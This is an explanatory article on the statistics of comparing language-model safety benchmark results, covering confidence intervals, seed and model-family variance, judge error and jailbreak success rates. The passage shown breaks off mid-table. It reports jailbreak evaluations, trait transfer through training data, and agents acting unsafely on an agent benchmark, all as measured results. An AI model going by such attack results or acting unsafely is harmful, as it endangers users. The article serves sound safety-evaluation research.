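# Random seeds, model families and confidence intervals in comparisons of language-model safety benchmark results

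## What is compared, and what a confidence interval is about

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for testing whether a language model produces harmful output. Some prompts ask outright for something dangerous or illegal, and others hide the request in a story or a translation task. The model under test answers each prompt, and a judge labels each response safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. The unsafe rate is the share of responses labelled unsafe. Benchmarks vary widely in size. Among the suites that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) covers, Simple Safety Tests has 100 short prompts, AirBench 2024 has 5,694 and SALAD-Bench has 21,318.

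Published results often rank models, but even a single unsafe rate means little until the reader knows which responses it is a share of. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese safety benchmark, reports unsafe rates for four models, from 11.06% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 28.43% for Kimi-K2.5. These rates exclude responses whose labels stayed in dispute. *IndicSafe* (2026), which put 6,000 prompts across 12 Indic languages to each of ten models, reports that 18.7% of all 60,000 responses were unsafe. That denominator includes refusals and ambiguous answers. Counting only responses labelled safe or unsafe raises the rate to 27.0%.

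### The standard error and the 95% interval

An unsafe rate from a few hundred prompts is an estimate. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, describes an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of some underlying population quantity. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand: the thing in the world that the researcher wants to know. The standard error expresses how far the estimate would typically move if the researcher drew the data afresh. For the mean of n independent observations with standard deviation s,

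SE = s / √n

and for a share p of yes-or-no labels this becomes

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The usual 95% confidence interval runs from p − 1.96 × SE to p + 1.96 × SE. In a constructed example, a judge labels 80 of a model's 400 responses unsafe. The unsafe share, p, is then 0.20, the standard error (SE) is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.02, and the interval runs from 16.1% to 23.9%. Halving its width would take 1,600 prompts.

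A 95% confidence interval is built by a procedure that, over many repeats of the study, would produce intervals containing the estimand about 95% of the time. Most of the trouble in comparing safety results comes from ambiguity about what counts as a repeat. It could mean new answers from the same model to the same prompts, new prompts, a new training run, or different models altogether. The formula doesn't determine this, so the researcher decides it, often without noticing, by choosing what to count as n.

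The simple formula also fails near zero, where the safest models score. If the judge finds no unsafe response among 400, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Chandrahas's library offers two standard replacements for yes-or-no scores, the Wilson interval and the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. For 0 out of 400, their upper limits are 0.95% and 0.92%. Short benchmarks provide weak evidence about unsafe rates this low. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1% would give no unsafe responses to 100 independent prompts 37% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 prompts to reduce that chance to below 5%.

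### Generators, and two kinds of claim

Here, "generator" means the system under comparison, which can have any of three roles. It can answer the benchmark itself, as the ten models in *IndicSafe* did. It can write training data for other models. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) compared six models in this role. Each wrote 10,000 training examples per setting, and the researchers measured how much 99 "student" models improved after training on them. A generator can also write the test prompts. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes a framework that automatically generates test scenarios for AI agents and averages the verdicts of four model judges. When a generator writes training data or test prompts, other models produce the unsafe responses, and the generator's effect can be observed only through those models.

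The claim "model B is safer than model A on these prompts" concerns two named models, so testing twenty more would add no support for it. The qualifier "on these prompts" is necessary because the result can change with the benchmark. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes a Llama-8B model, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, whose harmfulness rate was well below the initial model's on one benchmark and above it on another.

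The claim "generator B's data makes models safer" is about models in general, including those not fine-tuned in the study. Evidence for it therefore has to come from several models, and these have to come from several families because models that share a developer's base model or training recipe tend to behave alike.

Kim and colleagues trained all 99 students from one base model, Llama-3.1-8B. That was a sensible way to isolate the generator's effect, but it leaves open whether the ranking would hold for students of another family. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, compared models as generators of multilingual training data and repeated part of the comparison on base models from four families. The rank correlation between the generator rankings for any two base models ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 (1 would mean identical order). Miranda and colleagues call the ranking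 stable, which is fair for the generators near the top. But OLMo 3 7B Instruct ranked second of twelve generators when the student was also an OLMo model, and tenth on each of the other three base models.

Subliminal learning is a case closer to safety than those tests of language skill. In it, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from unrelated data, such as number sequences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) credits the finding to Cloud and colleagues, who observed it when teacher and student shared a base model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports essentially no effect in Ministral and a substantially larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma. A researcher who tested only one of these families could have concluded that the effect was absent, modest or large, depending on the family.

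### How many observations are there?

In a hypothetical study with invented numbers, generators A and B each produce one set of safety fine-tuning data. The researchers take fifteen base models, three from each of five families, and fine-tune each one on each data set with three different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run. This gives 15 × 2 × 3 = 90 fine-tuned models. Each answers the same 400 prompts once, for a total of 36,000 responses, 18,000 per data set. The scale is realistic, since Miranda and colleagues trained 240 student models.

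The researchers want to estimate the difference between the unsafe rates under B's data and under A's. Suppose both rates are near 20%. If they use n = 18,000 for each rate, the standard error of the difference is √(0.16/18,000 + 0.16/18,000) = 0.0042. The 95% interval then extends 0.8 percentage points either way, so a gap of two points would look decisive. Whether 18,000 is the right n depends on the estimand.

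*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions of a similar kind. The same distinction applies to unsafe rates, and the two kinds of rate need different confidence intervals.

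Each prompt has its own probability of drawing an unsafe answer from a given model. Suppose a benchmark has 400 prompts, of which 300 have a probability of 0.05 and 100 have a probability of 0.65, for an average of 0.20. The total variance of a label is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Of this, 0.0925 comes from chance in the model's answers to a given prompt, and 0.0675 comes from differences between prompts. If the researcher cares only about these 400 prompts, a repeat would use the same ones, so only the 0.0925 counts and the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. If the prompts represent a wider population, a repeat would draw new ones, so the full 0.16 counts and the standard error is 2.0 points.

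NIST's own summary of the work, *New Report*, reaches the same conclusion from tests of 22 language models. The familiar formula s/√n gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Evaluators have to collect several answers per question to separate the two variances. Keller and colleagues also use generalized linear mixed models, regressions in which every question has its own random difficulty. These give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes a comparison that also includes a random term for each prompt, because each prompt recurs across conditions and runs.

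NIST's distinction is about questions, but it also applies to seeds and families. The researcher can treat the three seeds as the only runs of interest or as a sample of possible runs, and the five families as the only families of interest or as a sample of a larger group. These choices determine whether a repeat of the constructed study would draw new seeds or new families, and therefore how many independent units the study has.

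| What the researcher wants to know | What a repeat would draw afresh | Independent units |
|---|---|---|
| How these 90 fine-tuned models behave on these 400 prompts | Answers | 36,000 responses |
| How these 90 models behave on prompts of this kind | Prompts and answers | 400 prompts, fewer if many share a template |
| What the two data sets do to these 15 base models, on these prompts | Training runs and answers | 90 runs, 45 on each data set |
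| What the two data sets do to base models in general, on these prompts | Families, base models, training runs and answers | 5 families, or up to 15 base models if family hardly matters |

Seeds belong in the table because, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports, harmfulness scores differ between models fine-tuned on the same data with only the seed changed. A rough formula puts the rows together. For the estimated difference between B and A, when every factor counts as a sample,

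variance ≈ F/5 + M/15 + S/45 + P/400 + R/18,000

Here F is the variance of the difference across families, M across base models within a family, S across pairs of training runs, P across prompts and R across pairs of responses. (The sketch ignores interactions, such as a prompt that is hard for only one family.) If the researcher treats a factor as fixed, its term drops out. The 18,000 in the earlier calculation is the right divisor only for R. More prompts would shrink P/400 but not F/5, so if families differ at all in how they respond to the two data sets, having only five families soon limits precision. Chandrahas, following Evan Miller's 2024 paper on error bars, warns that treating repeated answers to one question as independent understates the standard error.

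The correct row of the table depends on the purpose. A developer who will only ever fine-tune the fifteen base models in the study can leave out the variation between families, but a developer with a model from a sixth family needs to include it. Each generator in the constructed study wrote its data only once, so "generator B's data" has to mean the one data set that B wrote, and the study cannot measure how much the result would change if A and B wrote new data. Miranda and colleagues repeated the data generation three times with different seeds for this reason.

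### When two rates are comparable

All of this concerns sampling error, but two rates can have narrow intervals and still not be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out conditions for comparing attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that, according to a judge, an attacker gets a model to fulfil. They start from the premise that researchers compare estimands and use the observed rates as evidence about them. The conditions are conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the two estimands, and measurement validity, meaning that each observed rate accurately measures its estimand.

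Their example of incoherence comes from a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the attack with the lower rate, the researchers sampled one response per prompt. For the other, they sampled 392 responses per prompt, eight under each of 49 decoding settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. If a single response succeeds with probability 0.01, at least one of 392 succeeds with probability 0.98. The two rates therefore measure different events, and the gap between them would not show which attack works better, however large the sample. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the 392-response attack's settings and scored one response at a time, the success rate stayed around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (the most random settings).

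Validity most often fails at the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that the attack which ranked first under keyword matching ranked last under a language-model judge with written scoring criteria. They recommend explicit definitions of success, equal numbers of attempts and validated judges. Using one judge for both sides does not remove the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected rate as

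expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Working back from those figures, the judge catches 76% of unsafe responses from one system and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, against 90% and 30% for the other.

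The constructed study meets the coherence condition fairly easily, because every model answers the same 400 prompts once, under the same decoding settings, and one judge applies one definition of "unsafe". Validity is harder to establish. Models trained on A's data may refuse curtly while those trained on B's give long, hedged answers, and the judge may misclassify one style more often than the other. With errors like those in the example and 18,000 responses a side, the naive interval would extend only about one point either side of a 14-point gap, even though the true rates are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and correcting for them where they differ. In the constructed study, this means checking by hand a sample of responses from models trained on each data set. If TPR and FPR are known, the true rate can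 be estimated as (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 0.5 for both systems in the example.

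## What a random seed changes in a safety result

Suppose the researchers in the constructed study have checked their judge and corrected both rates. If they repeat the whole study with the same data, prompts and settings but new seeds, the rates will still change somewhat, because training a language model and generating answers from it both involve random choices. The stage at which a seed acts affects both the size of the change and what can be inferred from it.

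### What each seed fixes

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. The sampling seed fixes these draws. The temperature setting controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so the sampling seed should make no difference.

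The fine-tuning seed sets the order of the training examples. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the seed also sets the starting values of the added weights. The pretraining seed sets the random starting values of all the model's weights and the order of the pretraining text.

| Seed that changes | What stays the same | What the repeats are evidence about |
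|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The trained model | How this one model behaves |
| Fine-tuning | The base model and the fine-tuning data | What this fine-tuning does to this base model |
| Pretraining | The pretraining data and all later training | What this data and training tend to produce |

Suppose a researcher pretrains a base models on the same data, fine-tunes each of them b times, and runs every resulting model through the benchmark c times. With the prompts held fixed, the variance of the average unsafe rate is

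variance ≈ V_pre/a + V_fine/(a × b) + V_ans/(a × b × c)

where V_pre is the variance between pretraining runs, V_fine between fine-tuning runs on one base model, and V_ans between repeated passes through the benchmark by one model. Extra passes raise c, which shrinks only the last term. With one base model and one fine-tuning run, the variance can't fall below V_pre + V_fine, and the data give no estimate of either, because a single run has no spread.

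In a hypothetical example, a fine-tuning procedure produces models whose true unsafe rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. The researchers train one model, whose true rate happens to be 24%. If they collect 100 answers to each of 400 prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points and the confidence interval narrows around 24%. This estimate is accurate for the model but four points too high for the procedure, and the researchers cannot detect that error from the 40,000 answers because they all come from one model.

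Which seed to vary depends on how the generator is used. If the generator is a finished model that answers the benchmark, new sampling seeds are enough for a claim about that model. If it writes training data for other models, the researcher needs new fine-tuning seeds. The three seeds in the constructed study are fine-tuning seeds. Each of the study's fifteen base models comes from a single pretraining run, so random variation from pretraining is part of M, the variance between base models, and adding fine-tuning seeds cannot separate it out.

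### Repeated answers from one model

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a finished model changes its decision about a harmful request. Larsen tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 such requests: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request at four temperatures between 0 and 1, with five seeds at each temperature, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response a refusal, partial help or compliance. Larsen's Safety Stability Index for a request is the share of a model's 20 responses that carry the most common label, so a value of 1 means all 20 responses received the same label.

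On average, 24.9% of requests received more than one label, with a range of 18% to 28% across models. The share of individual labels that are noise is smaller, because a single odd response out of 20 is enough to put a request in this group. The 20 responses also come from different temperatures as well as different seeds. With the temperature held at 1.0, the five seeds produced more than one label for 19.4% of requests on average. Using three labels also raises the count. When Larsen merged partial help with compliance, the overall figure fell from 24.9% to 17.8%, and when he merged it with refusal, it fell to 11.4%.

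How often a single response gets the majority label is a more direct measure of the risk in testing once. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response had the most common of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, it matched the majority of the five seeds 90.3% of the time. Both figures are slightly too high because the single response also counts toward the majority. They also come from a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, under which 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B drew more than one label, compared with 27.3% under Claude.

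The changes were concentrated in certain topics. Average stability was 0.57 for requests for copyrighted text and 0.99 for requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that reproducing copyrighted text falls near the boundary of what models classify as harmful. A benchmark with many requests near that boundary will therefore look much less stable than one with few, even for the same model.

### Repeated fine-tuning

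*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, from the National Research Council Canada, is the closest published parallel to the constructed study's three seeds. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of two general instruction data sets, Dolly and Alpaca, without safety-related questions. They repeated every run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs, or passes through the data. Each saved model answered the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled which answers fulfilled the request.

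The widest spread across seeds was in Llama-1B fine-tuned on Dolly, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests after four epochs. The range appears to come from tests at temperature 0.7, in which case it reflects randomness in both training and answering. For a rate near 78% on 440 prompts, sampling gives a standard error of at most 2 points, and five results with that error would span 4.6 points on average. Sampling could therefore account for up to about half of the nine-point range. This range is also wider than a typical one because it is the widest from 20 combinations of model, data set and epoch.

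Even so, a nine-point range is large enough to change a comparison. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped. The researchers point out that they might have reached the opposite conclusion with only one seed.

The study's main finding was much less sensitive to the seed. Fine-tuning on either data set made both open models substantially more harmful than their base models with every seed tested. The seed changed only the size of the increase, as expected when an effect is large compared with the spread between seeds.

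However, repeating a result with new seeds does not show whether it holds for other models, training data or fine-tuning settings. The same researchers found that one epoch of fine-tuning on the Dolly questions made Llama-1B safer if the answers came from the model itself. GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, also came out safer on average than its base model, perhaps because OpenAI applies its own safety measures. The group's follow-up, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, varied the base model and the LoRA settings instead of the seed. On four tasks with checkable answers, only Llama-1B became more harmful on average. The safety of two 8B models changed little, and Qwen-4B became safer.

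### Repeated pretraining

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a model twice, so until recently there was little evidence on whether a second run would produce a model with the same weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, avoided this cost by using DataDecide, a public collection of small models. It includes 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of pretraining text and filtering. For each recipe, it has three 1-billion-parameter models that differ only in their pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same safety post-training, which follows pretraining and teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained each base model with two post-training seeds, which changed only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models.

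Every model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. A judge model then determined how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. Chang and colleagues compared models in pairs by correlating these rates across the prompts. Because 20 responses give only a rough estimate of a rate, even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation r by the models' reliabilities:

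corrected r = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

Here ρ_a and ρ_b are the correlations each model's results would have with those from a fresh set of 20 responses by the same model. In one group of twelve models, the correction raised the average correlation between copies of one pretraining run from 0.930 to 0.984.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt which nearly always succeeds on one also does on the other |
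|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run (only the post-training seed differs) | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Nearly always" here means at least nine times in ten. A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The particular run therefore affected which prompts a model failed on about five times as much as the data did.

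The data recipe clearly matters more for how often a model fails than for its pattern of failures. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's average failure rate over all the prompts, then divided the variance in that rate across the 150 models among three sources. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the recipe runs from 12% to 70%.

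A simple model explains why the two questions have different answers. Write the rate of model m on prompt i as

rate = L_m + D_i + E_mi

where L is the model's overall level of compliance, D is how hard the prompt is for models in general to refuse, and E is whatever is peculiar to this model on this prompt. The correlation between two models ignores L completely: if one of them complied five points more often on every prompt, the correlation would stay the same. It depends on D, which all models share, and on E, which copies of one pretraining run largely share and separate runs do not. In the average rate, D contributes the same amount to every model and E mostly cancels out over thousands of prompts, which leaves L.

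The published numbers are enough to check how much of E cancels. With a correlation of 0.811, about 19% of the variance across prompts is specific to each model. A rate lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across prompts is at most 0.5, and that of E is at most 0.5 × √0.19 = 0.22. If E were independent from one prompt to the next, its average over 3,212 prompts would have a standard deviation of no more than 0.22/√3,212, or 0.4 percentage points. Yet Chang and colleagues found that a single model's average rate typically lies 3.4 points from its recipe's average. Most of this distance must come from shifts that many prompts share, such as a general readiness to comply. The post-training seed has a similar effect on a smaller scale. It barely changes the pattern of failures across prompts (the correlation is 0.984), but it still accounts for 19% of the variance in the average rate.

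Both kinds of change can mislead someone who tests one model. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons gave the opposite order to the averages of all six models per recipe. Rankings of the test prompts were even less stable. Many of the prompts came from 91 templates, and the template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. Some of the disagreement is noise, since each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, but that noise affects both figures. A study that compares generators of test prompts on a single target model could therefore rank them partly by the quirks of that model's pretraining.

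It is unclear how far these results carry over to larger models. All the models had at most 1 billion parameters and the same architecture. They also had the same post-training procedure, except in one check that used different safety data on a single recipe. The gap between a shared run and a shared recipe was somewhat smaller at 1 billion parameters (0.17) than at 150 or 300 million (0.20 and 0.21), but three sizes on one recipe are too few to establish a trend. The judge also misclassified many refusals as compliance. The average compliance rate was 0.528 by the judge's labels and 0.278 after a correction based on human labels. Human labels on four of the models still showed closer agreement within a run than between runs, so the judge did not create the effect, but the interval for the size of the effect was wide.

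### Hardware nondeterminism

Fixing every seed does not guarantee the same result. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models do not always add in the same order. A small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks, and the rest of the response then follows from that token. During training, a small difference alters every later update.

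Larsen ran each request with five seeds at temperature 0, where deterministic inference would produce the same text every time. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. Depending on the model, between 5% and 12% of requests received more than one label. Some of these changes came from the judge, which ran at a nonzero temperature. Qwen 2.5's five responses were identical for 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. Judge noise therefore accounts for at least nine of that model's 81 requests with mixed labels, and probably more, because this check covers only requests with identical responses.

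Chang and colleagues found that hardware made almost no difference in post-training. They trained twelve models again with the same seeds, changing only how part of the work was spread over the GPUs. After correction, the old and new versions correlated at 0.9999, and refusal rates on the sets of prompts moved by at most 2.2 points.

Chang and colleagues pretrained one DataDecide model twice more with the same seed, so that the starting weights and data order were the same. After post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of a single run. Repeating the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between different seeds and a single run, and on harmless prompts it closed none of it. In further reruns, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no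 detectable difference.

In a short test of three runs with the same seed, code and settings, nearly all the blocks of weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step. By the end of a full rerun with the same seed, the weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as those of a run with a different seed were. Small differences have less effect in post-training, possibly because it is much shorter and starts from a model that has already done most of its learning.

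A recorded fine-tuning seed therefore helps anyone trying to reproduce a result, at least in a setup like this one, but a recorded pretraining seed does not replace the saved weights.

### Why a total can hold steady while single prompts change

Benchmark totals can be fairly stable even when many individual decisions change from run to run, as *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The benchmark tests agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with files and software tools, on 155 cases. In each case a fixed rule checks the files and logs for a particular unsafe action, so no judge model adds variation. Jin and colleagues ran one agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, three times on 60 of the cases. It acted unsafely in 25, 25 and 29 of them, an average of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. They conclude that the aggregate result is reasonably robust for this agent,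 though three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Individual cases varied more between runs than these totals suggest. The 60 cases came from 30 categories, two from each. In 16 categories, the number of unsafe outcomes was the same in all three runs. It varied by one in 11 categories and by two in the remaining three. At least 17 of the 60 cases therefore had different outcomes in different runs.

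The total number of unsafe answers stays fairly steady between runs because changes in opposite directions cancel. If a prompt has probability p of getting an unsafe answer, its label differs between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). Let D be the expected number of labels that differ between two runs of the same model. Each change is as likely to go from safe to unsafe as the reverse, so if the prompts are independent, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of √D.

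The earlier example had 400 prompts, 300 with a probability of 0.05 and 100 with a probability of 0.65. Between two runs, about 74 labels (18.5%) change, but the totals typically differ by only √74, or about 8.6 responses (2.2 percentage points).

The same reasoning fits the agent results. A case whose outcome varies over three runs must differ in two of the three pairs of runs, so two runs differed on at least 11 cases on average. If those changes were independent, they would partly cancel and leave a typical difference of √11, or 3.3 cases, between totals. The observed differences were 0, 4 and 4, so the totals were about as stable as independent changes would make them.

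Whether that is stable enough depends on the size of the gap the researcher wants to detect. In the full results of Jin and colleagues, with one run of each agent on 155 cases, Codex acted unsafely in 44.5% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 41.8% with GPT-5.5. The difference is four cases, no more than the difference between two runs of the same agent on the smaller set. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study, 15.5%, and random variation in the answers could hardly explain the gap between that rate and the two Codex rates.

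The changes must also be independent to cancel out. They cancel well when one model gives new answers to many unrelated prompts, and less well when the benchmark is short or many prompts share a template and tend to change together. They do not cancel when a shift affects all prompts in the same direction, which new training runs appear to have caused in the experiments of Chang and colleagues. In the constructed study, a fine-tuning seed might make a model slightly more willing to comply with every prompt. Its unsafe rate would then be too high, by just as much on 4,000 prompts as on 400. Only more training runs would average out the error.

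## Why two or three seeds are too few

The constructed study has only three training runs for each base model on each data set. The average of three runs is still noisy, and the spread among them is a poor estimate of that noise. The problem predates safety benchmarks. Chang and colleagues cite two papers, from 2021 and 2022, in which models that differed only in training seed reached nearly equal accuracy but disagreed on individual predictions.

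### The noise and the estimate of the noise

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one base model on one data set with S seeds, and the S unsafe rates have a standard deviation of s. If the rates vary roughly normally from seed to seed, the 95% confidence interval for their long-run average extends either side of the observed mean by

half-width = t(S − 1) × s / √S

where t(S − 1) is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. It replaces the usual 1.96 because the researcher has only the estimate s and not the true standard deviation, σ.

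| Seeds | Half-width if σ were known | Half-width with s | 95% interval for σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39σ | 8.98s | 0.45s to 32s |
| 3 | 1.13σ | 2.48s | 0.52s to 6.3s |
| 5 | 0.88σ | 1.24s | 0.60s to 2.9s |
| 10 | 0.62σ | 0.72s | 0.69s to 1.8s |

The second column shows the noise in the mean alone, which shrinks slowly as seeds are added. The third column adds the width that comes from estimating σ. This added width is more than half of the total at two or three seeds and has almost disappeared at ten.

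The last column follows from the chi-squared distribution of (S − 1)s²/σ², which has S − 1 degrees of freedom. With three seeds, s is below σ 63% of the time and below half of σ 22% of the time. With ten seeds, s is below half of σ 1.3% of the time. Three runs that agree closely are therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuning procedure is stable.

Papers often report a mean plus or minus the standard deviation, s, which is easy to mistake for a 95% interval. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 41.0 ± 2.5% for a fine-tuned Llama model over three seeds. The 95% interval for the mean is two and a half times as wide, from about 35% to 47%.

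The formula also assumes that seeds produce ordinary random variation, but sometimes a run goes wrong. In a study of reasoning, not safety, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*) fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. The model scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. In the low run, 41% of answers lacked the final line used for scoring, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that this looks more like an occasional failure than symmetric noise. If a procedure fails in a fraction q of runs, the probability that no failure appears in S runs with different seeds is (1 − q)^S. For a failure that occurs in one run in ten, that probability is 73% with three seeds and 35% with ten.

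### One base model in the constructed study

One of the fifteen base models in the constructed study is safer than most. Its unsafe rates with three seeds are 11%, 13% and 12% after fine-tuning on A's data, and 12%, 10% and 11% after fine-tuning on B's. The means are 12% and 11%, so the estimated difference (B minus A) is −1 percentage point.

Both sets of rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the pooled variance is 1, with 2 + 2 = 4 degrees of freedom. The standard error of the difference is √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.82 points, and the t multiplier is 2.78. The 95% interval for the difference is therefore −3.3 to +1.3 points. On this base model, B's data might lower the unsafe rate by more than a quarter or raise it by about a tenth.

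With only one seed per data set, the researcher would have seen one of nine possible pairs of rates. B's data look safer in six of the pairs, A's look safer in one, and the rates tie in two. B's unsafe rate minus A's ranges from −3 points to +1. A researcher who drew the −3 pair would report that B's data cut the unsafe rate from 13% to 10%, and one who drew the +1 pair would recommend A.

The standard deviation of 1 point is also suspiciously small. At a rate near 12%, random variation across 400 answers can produce a standard deviation of up to √(0.12 × 0.88/400) = 1.6 points, even if the training seed has no effect. The three results may well be close together by luck, in which case even the interval from −3.3 to +1.3 is too narrow.

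### The chance of a wrong sign

How often a comparison points the wrong way depends on the size of the true difference, δ, relative to the seed standard deviation, σ. The mean of S independent runs has variance σ²/S, so the difference between two such means has variance 2σ²/S. The estimate is then roughly normal around δ, and it falls on the wrong side of zero with probability

P(wrong sign) = Φ( −δ√S / (σ√2) )

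where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

A correct sign is a weaker result than an interval that excludes zero. For that, the estimate has to lie more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. It will do so in 80% of studies if the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, that is, if δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/S). Solving for S gives the number of seeds per arm (each side of the comparison):

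S ≈ 2 × (2.80 × σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

| True difference | Wrong sign, 1 seed per arm | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | Seeds per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of σ | 36% | 27% | 13% | 63 |
| Equal to σ | 24% | 11% | 1.3% | 16 |
| Twice σ | 8% | 0.7% | below 0.01% | 4 |

Power is the chance that the study detects the difference. The formula assumes σ is known, so it slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed. When σ is estimated from the data, the last two rows need 17 and 6 seeds. All these figures are for one base model. More seeds cannot make up for too few model families, because they don't reduce the variance between families.

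Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this calculation for their Greek models after finding that changing only the seed moved the score by 7.7 points, more than any change of data or recipe they had tested. With σ at 4.4 points and a stricter target of 90% power, they needed about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they could run.

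Those numbers are uncertain because σ was estimated from three runs. The 95% interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and the required number of seeds grows with the square of σ. Across that interval, detecting the 6.3-point effect could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per arm.

The number of seeds a safety comparison needs varies just as much with σ. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* covers four training objectives, for which the standard deviation of the attack success rate over three seeds ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points. Detecting a two-point difference with 80% power would take about 25 seeds per arm at the highest standard deviation, while three would be enough at the lowest.

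### Reversals in published comparisons

Two recent studies outside safety, one on mathematics and one on compressed models, show how often changing the seed changes which method scores higher.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a model on its own solutions to mathematics problems. One, called STaR, keeps solutions that reach the known correct answer, while the other keeps those that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. For each method, they divided the number of problems the model could solve before training but not afterwards by the number it had newly learned to solve. A ratio above 1 means that the model lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained.

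| Seed | STaR: lost / gained | Majority vote: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 / 27 = 0.70 | 11 / 20 = 0.55 |
| 1 | 17 / 23 = 0.74 | 29 / 19 = 1.53 |
| 2 | 10 / 22 = 0.45 | 24 / 18 = 1.33 |

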